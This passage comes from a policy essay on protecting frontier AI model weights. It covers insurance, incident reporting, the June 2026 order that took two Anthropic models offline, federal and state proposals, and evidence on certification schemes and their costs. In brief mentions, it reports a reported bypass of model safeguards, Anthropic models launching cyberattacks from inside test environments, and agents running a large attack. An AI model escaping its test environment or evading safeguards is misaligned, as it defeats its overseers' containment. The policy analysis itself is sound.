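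An insurer can demand safeguards before it sells a policy, or charge less to firms that have them. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle quickly which AI risks insurers may exclude, and to require government suppliers to have explicit cover for those risks. Insurers would struggle to price cover for weight theft because they have no confirmed case from which to estimate the cost. Many cyber policies also exclude some attacks by states. Insurance is therefore more likely to encourage defences against criminals than against intelligence services.

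Large customers can demand a certificate in their contracts, as many already demand SOC 2 reports. They have good reason to ask how their own data is protected, but less reason to pay for protecting the model weights, because a stolen copy would not interrupt their service.

### Reporting a break-in

Incident reports help a regulator warn other companies and decide where to send inspectors. In March 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group, proposed that NIST specify which security incidents companies must always report. Without such a list, a company can decide that an embarrassing breach wasn't serious enough to report, much as OpenAI decided not to tell the police about the intruder in its staff forum.

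Mitch and colleagues sketch a mandatory regime in which developers would have to report serious incidents, including unauthorised access, data theft and the compromise of critical systems. The regulator would publish a yearly summary of common weaknesses without naming companies.

In one example, a late report counts as a "moderate" violation, with a fine of between $100,000 and $500,000. The upper figure is only half the maximum penalty under SB 53, so a developer might rather pay it than tell investors that its best model had been stolen. If the regulator also fined the developer for the breach itself, staff would have another reason not to look hard for breaches. The regulator should therefore punish concealment much more heavily than a breach the developer reports promptly.

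### The order that took two models offline

In June 2026, the US government showed how enforcement can work without an agreed standard. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting the models down for everyone. Fable 5 became publicly available again after 18 days.

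Researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary about it. Rasser writes that it remains unclear whether anyone independent checked the finding. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern, so the company had no clear list of what to fix.

The legal basis was also uncertain. The government cited export-control law, but it is unsettled whether that law applies when a foreigner uses a model that stays on an American server. An Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June and argued that no statute allowed the order. Executive Order 14409, signed ten days earlier, had ruled out mandatory licensing.

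The government had strong means of enforcement but had published no security requirement and no method for checking compliance. Under Mitch and colleagues' mandatory regime, Anthropic would normally have first received a list of faults and a deadline. The June order concerned the misuse of a model, not theft. If the problem had been weak protection of the weights, taking the model offline would have hurt customers without recovering any stolen copy. A regulator would need other remedies for weak protection, such as a ban on making new copies or a halt to training until the company had secured its systems.

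### Proposals for a permanent system

Rasser wants Congress to create a security review agency, with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation as its technical core. The agency would review frontier models for 30 days before release. If a serious and urgent threat appeared, the agency would have 72 hours for an emergency review and could then issue a temporary order. The order would lapse without independent confirmation and a written decision within 30 days. Courts could review the result. A narrow flaw might require only a software fix and monitoring.

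This would have given Anthropic a much fairer process in June. Critics say the Center is too politicised to be a credible regulator. Rasser agrees that it is in its present form, and proposes fixed terms for its leaders and protected funding. His plan is less suited to preventing theft, because the review comes only shortly before release. The agency would also need the power to inspect a company before it trains a model.

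Others want the president to act. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington must treat the security of frontier developers as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. IAPS's *After Mythos* similarly calls for protection that matches the risk to national security. A president can issue an executive order faster than Congress can pass a law, but the next president can reverse it just as quickly.

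In June 2026, OpenAI published a proposal to write recent and pending state laws into federal law, an approach it calls "reverse federalism" (Khan, 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). This would give developers one set of rules, but those rules would share a weakness of current state laws, which mostly require a company to follow a security policy that it wrote itself.

California may try to correct that weakness. On 18 November, Governor Newsom released recommendations under which the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing during training, development and deployment, and be able to order an emergency shutdown. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) adds that two recently signed laws provide for independent verification organisations and a public registry of AI auditors. The state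 could therefore have approved auditors before it has a security standard to audit companies against.

The federal government has finished a framework for reviewing frontier models but has not published it. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) calls it a de facto licensing system and notes that outsiders don't know which models it covers. Only participating companies, including Nvidia, can see the details, according to The Morning Dispatch's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*. Data vendors can't follow requirements they aren't allowed to read, though there may be good reasons to hide the tests from attackers.

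Any powerful regulator could also misuse its position. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want to avoid new machinery that could, for example, concentrate power in a few companies. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects governments to take more control of AI for security reasons and fears that intelligence agencies or political appointees will end up in charge of it. Published standards, written reasons and court review would reduce the risk of misuse, because officials would have to show which rule a company had broken.

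### Reaching chip makers and data vendors

Most of these proposals start with the developer, so they reach its suppliers only if someone extends them.

| Route | Chip makers and data centres | Data vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory regime | Directly if the law names them; otherwise through the developer's security plan | The same |
| Federal authorisation | Cloud companies directly, through FedRAMP; chip makers through purchase conditions | Through flow-down terms |
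| Industry certification | As members, or by requiring certificates from their customers | A shared certificate could replace many questionnaires |
| Voluntary collaboration | Threat intelligence and security testing | Probably little, since small firms attract less official attention |
| False Claims Act | If they sell to the government or supply a firm that does | The same |
| Insurance | If they buy cover | The same, though small firms may not afford it |

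Companies in the top tier of the mandatory regime would have to assess their dependence on suppliers. That might lead a developer to inspect its data vendors, but it gives the developer no power over a chip maker with plenty of other customers. A law should therefore set duties for chip makers directly, starting with the protection of firmware keys. Brackett argues that companies and officials need to verify the whole supply chain instead of individual parts, and warns that policies will stall without agreement on what counts as trustworthy.

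Governments can influence data centres, which need land, permits and a great deal of electricity. The Future of Life Institute proposed giving AI companies privileged access to the power grid only if they take verifiable measures against foreign theft. A government could set that condition before construction begins, when stronger walls and separate networks are cheapest to add. The condition would have less effect on data centres that already have an electricity supply.

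Small data vendors would benefit most from a shared certificate, because one audit could satisfy several developers. But a security standard only stops a vendor from losing data, not from selling similar data to someone else. Dagher (2026) says in *America Must Protect Its Training Data* that US firms are selling training data to Chinese developers and that officials could use existing law to stop them. A developer that wants exclusive use of the data it commissions would also have to require it in the contract.

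## Do security standards work, and what do they cost?

A shared certificate is useful to a developer only if certified vendors are harder to break into. Some evidence comes from the United Kingdom, where the government has run a simple security standard called Cyber Essentials since 2014.

Cyber Essentials covers five areas: firewalls, secure settings, user accounts, protection against malware and security updates. A firm assesses itself, and an outside body reviews its answers. For the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, assessors also test a sample of the firm's systems. Certificates last a year. Just over 31,000 organisations held one in February 2024, fewer than 1% of those eligible, according to The Record.

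### Do certified firms make fewer insurance claims?

In the speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a UK government minister said that certified organisations were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim, and that the government could now "prove" the scheme works. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), published the same day, cites an earlier figure of 80%, which is based on claims from 2022 and compares certified and uncertified organisations with the same insurance policy.

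Neither figure proves that the certificate prevented claims, because careful firms may be more likely to get certified. Suppose, as an invented example, that the certificate has no effect, and that 1% of careful firms and 10% of careless firms make a claim each year. If 90% of certified firms are careful but only 10% of uncertified firms are, then 1.9% of certified firms will claim, compared with 9.1% of uncertified firms. Certified firms would be 79% less likely to claim, only because more of them are careful.

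Pye Tait Consulting's survey asked current and former certificate holders how fully they would have adopted the five sets of measures without the scheme. Their average answers ranged from 8.4 to 9.2 out of 10. These answers suggest that many firms would have adopted most of the measures anyway, though some probably overstated this. Firms that would have done so gained little protection from the certificate.

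The survey can't settle the question because it compared 606 current and former certificate holders with 516 organisations that had never been certified, without matching similar firms. It also measured opinions instead of attacks, partly because attacks are infrequent and firms may not disclose them. Of the holders, 82% were confident that the measures had improved their protection against common threats, but the uncertified organisations reported similarly high confidence in their own security.

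The minister also claimed that organisations that require their suppliers to be certified have fewer incidents at those suppliers. In the survey, only 8% of holders had noticed a fall in incidents since using the scheme to manage suppliers, and 57% found it too hard to tell. IASME's *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024* reports that incidents fell by around 80% at the investment firm St James's Place after it required Cyber Essentials Plus across its network. But this is one company's own account, published by the body that runs the scheme, and any other changes the company made might explain part of the fall.

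A better study would follow firms that had little choice about certification. In the survey, 35% of certificate holders said they first got certified mainly because government contracts required it. Researchers could compare these firms' claims before and after certification with those of similar firms that don't sell to the government.

### What predicts a breach

In *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, Woods and Seymour (2024) reviewed 18 studies of real organisations, 11 from industry and seven from universities. They looked for security measures that were consistently associated with fewer incidents.

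| Practice | Result |
|---|---|
| Hardening systems, for example by removing unneeded services | Firms were 5.58 times less likely to make an insurance claim |
| Running software that its maker no longer supports | About 3.7 times as likely to claim |
| Leaving one critical flaw unrepaired | 33% more likely to claim |
| Multifactor authentication on individual Microsoft accounts | 99% lower risk of a break-in |
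| Multifactor authentication across a whole firm | The smallest reduction in claims among 11 measures |

The last two rows may seem to conflict because a firm can turn on multifactor authentication for most accounts but miss the one an attacker uses. Woods and Seymour conclude that how a firm carries out a security measure matters more than whether it has one. They therefore think that rules requiring specific measures are unlikely to reduce risk.

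That conclusion may be too strong. The studies mostly compare firms that chose their own measures, so careful firms distort these results too. For example, firms with multifactor authentication were less likely to pay a ransom after an attack. Multifactor authentication doesn't help recover files, so those firms were probably better prepared in general. Both researchers also have ties to Coalition, a cyber insurer whose data supplied some of the evidence.

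The evidence on ISO/IEC 27001 is weaker still. In *Exploring the Adoption of the International Information Security Management System Standard*, Özmen, Heikkilä and Ojanen review earlier research, most of it on why firms seek the certificate and how investors react to it. Two studies of share prices, covering 32 and 25 companies, found no benefit, but a third, covering 111 announcements, found one. A higher share price shows that investors trust the certificate, but that trust could be misplaced.

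### From common crime to state attackers

Cyber Essentials is meant to stop common attacks from the internet, and Pye Tait Consulting says it does not address advanced, targeted ones. Even strong evidence that the scheme works would therefore be of little use to a frontier developer trying to protect itself against an intelligence service.

Protection can weaken against a determined attacker. In one study in Woods and Seymour's review, multifactor authentication tied to a device prevented 94% of attacks on Google accounts that began with phishing, but only 76% of targeted attacks, so the share that got through was four times as high. The study did not test whether a leading state would succeed even more often.

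Insurance data also misses the thefts that matter most here, because a developer that never discovered a theft of its model weights would count as having had none.

Researchers can't run the same study on frontier developers, because there are too few of them. If five developers adopted a standard that cut their yearly chance of a theft from 10% to 5%, and five others didn't, researchers would expect about two or three thefts in the first group and five in the second over ten years. That gap could easily be due to chance, even if the researchers heard about every theft. Simulated attacks are a more practical test, because a developer can learn from one without losing a model.

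### What compliance costs

Getting an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate typically takes six to 18 months and costs more than €50,000, according to research that Özmen and colleagues cite. The UK government puts the average cost of a significant cyber incident at £195,000. To pay for itself, a €50,000 certificate (roughly £43,000) would have to cut the chance of such an incident by about 22 percentage points over its three-year life.

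If a breach would cost $4.88 million, the average in an IBM study of 604 organisations, a cut of just over one percentage point would be enough. These figures leave out the customers a certificate may attract and the losses a breach causes to other firms. A breach at a small data vendor could cost the developer far more than the vendor, so the developer has good reason to help pay for the vendor's security.

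For developers, staff may cost much more than certificates. RAND's SL3 calls for at least two dozen security staff, who would cost $9.6 million a year at an assumed $400,000 each. SL4 calls for 100, who would cost $40 million a year, or 0.2% of revenue for a developer that earns $20 billion. But a start-up with 60 employees would have to hire 24 more to meet SL3.

The usual remedy is to match duties to risk, as the EU and California do with their thresholds. A start-up whose model is far behind the frontier doesn't need SL3, but a small company that trains a dangerous model does, because a thief could do as much harm with that model as with a large company's. The small company might have to rent a secure facility or work with a larger firm. Governments can also pay for basic security. One UK programme helped 311 small and vulnerable organisations get Cyber Essentials Plus for free.

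Research delays are harder to price. If security checks took half an hour from each researcher's eight-hour day, a team of 500 would lose the work of about 31 people. SL5's limits on training across several sites could slow research far more. To limit these delays, the SL5 draft reserves its strictest rules for the main model's weights.

Tighter access also means fewer outsiders can look for a model's faults. About 100 organisations have access under the US government's framework for frontier models, and there are no published criteria for joining them, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. State laws could discourage researchers too. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* found that none of the ten bills legally protects security researchers who use AI. Michigan's bill lists cyberattacks "assisted by a foundation model" among the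 dangers developers must address, so a cautious developer might block honest testers along with criminals.

Most outside testers don't need a copy of the weights. They can work through an interface on the developer's servers, which leaves the weights as secure as before. If developers published their criteria for granting access and reserved a quota of places for independent researchers, security rules would hinder outside testing less, and thieves would gain little.

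### Can a firm pass the audit and still be insecure?

A firm that wants a certificate only to win a contract has good reason to do the minimum. It may write policies that nobody reads, or leave its weakest systems out of the certificate's scope. Payment-card certificates have gone to firms with serious flaws, and a certificate can make security worse if managers take it to mean that the problem is solved.

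Pye Tait Consulting's survey included 53 organisations that had an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate but not Cyber Essentials. Of these, 42% (about 22) said they met only some of the Cyber Essentials requirements, which are supposed to be basic. This is a small number of organisations, and some may have had good reasons. Still, a customer who saw the more prestigious ISO/IEC 27001 certificate might have assumed they had the basics in place.

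Companies can also find security problems by working through a checklist. One large company told the evaluators that certification had alerted it to 500 to 600 computers near the end of their supported lives. Outdated software was one of the strongest predictors of an insurance claim in Woods and Seymour's review, so replacing those computers probably made the company safer, whatever its reason for seeking certification.

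Auditors can make it harder for insecure organisations to pass by testing systems as well as reading documents. Fewer than a third of the organisations certified under Cyber Essentials in the year to February 2024 had also passed the tests for Cyber Essentials Plus. For a frontier developer, the equivalent is a simulated theft by skilled testers, which RAND includes in SL3. A developer could still prepare specially for the test, so the testers should choose the date and the target.

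### Can fixed rules keep up with AI-assisted attacks?

Security standards often give firms a set number of days to fix a known flaw. RAND's SL3 allows seven days for critical updates to production systems. In a July 2026 attack, OpenAI's agents carried out tens of thousands of actions in one weekend, so a similar attack could start and finish within those seven days.

AI may also increase the number of known flaws. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* predicts that attackers will soon have frontier models that can find previously unseen ones. Suppose a developer receives 20 critical updates a year and installs each on the seventh day, when it is due. On average, 0.4 known critical flaws would be open. If AI tools raised the number of updates to 100, the average would be 1.9, even though the developer met every deadline. A two-day deadline would reduce it to about 0.5.

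Updating faster also carries a risk, because an attacker may have tampered with the update, as happened with LiteLLM. Deadlines for updates don't help with flaws that nobody has reported. Leicht writes that Anthropic's models have launched cyberattacks from inside the UK AI Security Institute's test environments, so testers need barriers that hold even when one part fails.

Liability rules would face the same problem. In the Harvard Gazette's *Time for government, business leaders to figure out AI cybersecurity regulation* (2026), former White House cyber official Robert Knake proposes protecting firms from liability if they have taken certain basic steps, such as using the latest known secure version of free software. This would reward good practice, but if the list of steps became outdated, it would also protect firms whose defences no longer worked. The computer scientist James Mickens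 warns in the same article that AI changes the threat, because outsiders can try to trick a model that is already running inside the data centre.

This is a good reason to update deadlines often, but a weak argument against standards in general. The UK reviews the Cyber Essentials requirements every 12 months, and a standard for frontier developers could revise its deadlines more often than that. Some safeguards also work however fast the attacker is. Nobody can attack an unneeded service once the developer removes it, and a hardware limit on outgoing data slows an AI agent as much as it slows a person.

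The United States and four allies treat existing security models as a strong foundation in their guidance on AI agents, according to National Law Review.

### Is it worth guarding a model that others will soon match?

If open-weight models, which anyone can download, match a closed model within months, securing the closed model only delays the harm. Leicht expects that open models running on consumer hardware will eventually pose the same risks as today's frontier models unless someone intervenes.

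The delay may still be valuable. Suppose open models are always nine months behind the frontier. A state that steals one frontier model gains up to nine months, but if it can steal every new model, it stays at the frontier permanently. Good security keeps that state nine months behind. It also gives software companies time, before criminals have a similar tool, to fix the flaws that a new model can find.

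The gap also depends partly on security. If rivals can copy a developer's training methods or distil its models, they can catch up sooner and may then publish what they build. The argument that open models will catch up in any case is therefore weaker if much of their progress comes from leaks.

The objection is much stronger for older models. Once anyone can download an equally capable model, the developer can reasonably stop paying for SL4 protection of the older model's weights. The EU's code already exempts models that are less capable than public ones. But the developer would still have to guard its users' data and its unreleased research, and prevent tampering with the model its customers use.

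### Who gains power from security rules

Strict security favours large companies, which can spread the cost over more revenue. In the UK, about 31% of large private firms have Cyber Essentials, compared with 0.2% of those with fewer than ten staff. If a much more expensive standard became a condition of buying chips or selling to governments, new companies could find it harder to compete with the leading developers.

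Governments may gain even more. Leicht argues that officials could use advanced AI to monitor chips and rival developers, and so keep control of the technology once they have it. He says this can begin without new laws because developers already let officials take part in security decisions, partly because they fear what the government would do if they refused. He accepts that the security risks are real, and proposes dividing the power between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the president and Congress, and between the government and outside bodies.

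A proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* criticises the current US framework because the same officials set the standards and check models against them, with no outside body with the right expertise to catch their mistakes. It would bring in independent research centres that the government already funds. Tech Policy Press wants a time limit on each review, after which the developer could release the model unless the government cited a legal power to stop it.

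The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) argues for simpler rules, based on the long-established precautions that McKinney and Python said in November 2026 developers should have taken. An earlier EFF piece, *EFF to Lawmakers* (Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly, 2026), urged lawmakers to focus on the dangers that the summer's break-ins had demonstrated and to close gaps in existing law.

The research on ordinary firms supports this approach's basic measures, such as fast repairs and fewer exposed services. Its rule that developers must isolate and monitor their tests gives officials little extra power, because it doesn't require a secret framework or a list of approved organisations.

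However, a law based only on demonstrated dangers might never cover states stealing model weights, because the victim may not find out. Lawmakers could require every developer to take the EFF's basic precautions and add stricter duties, with published criteria and court review, only for the few models that a state would most want to steal.
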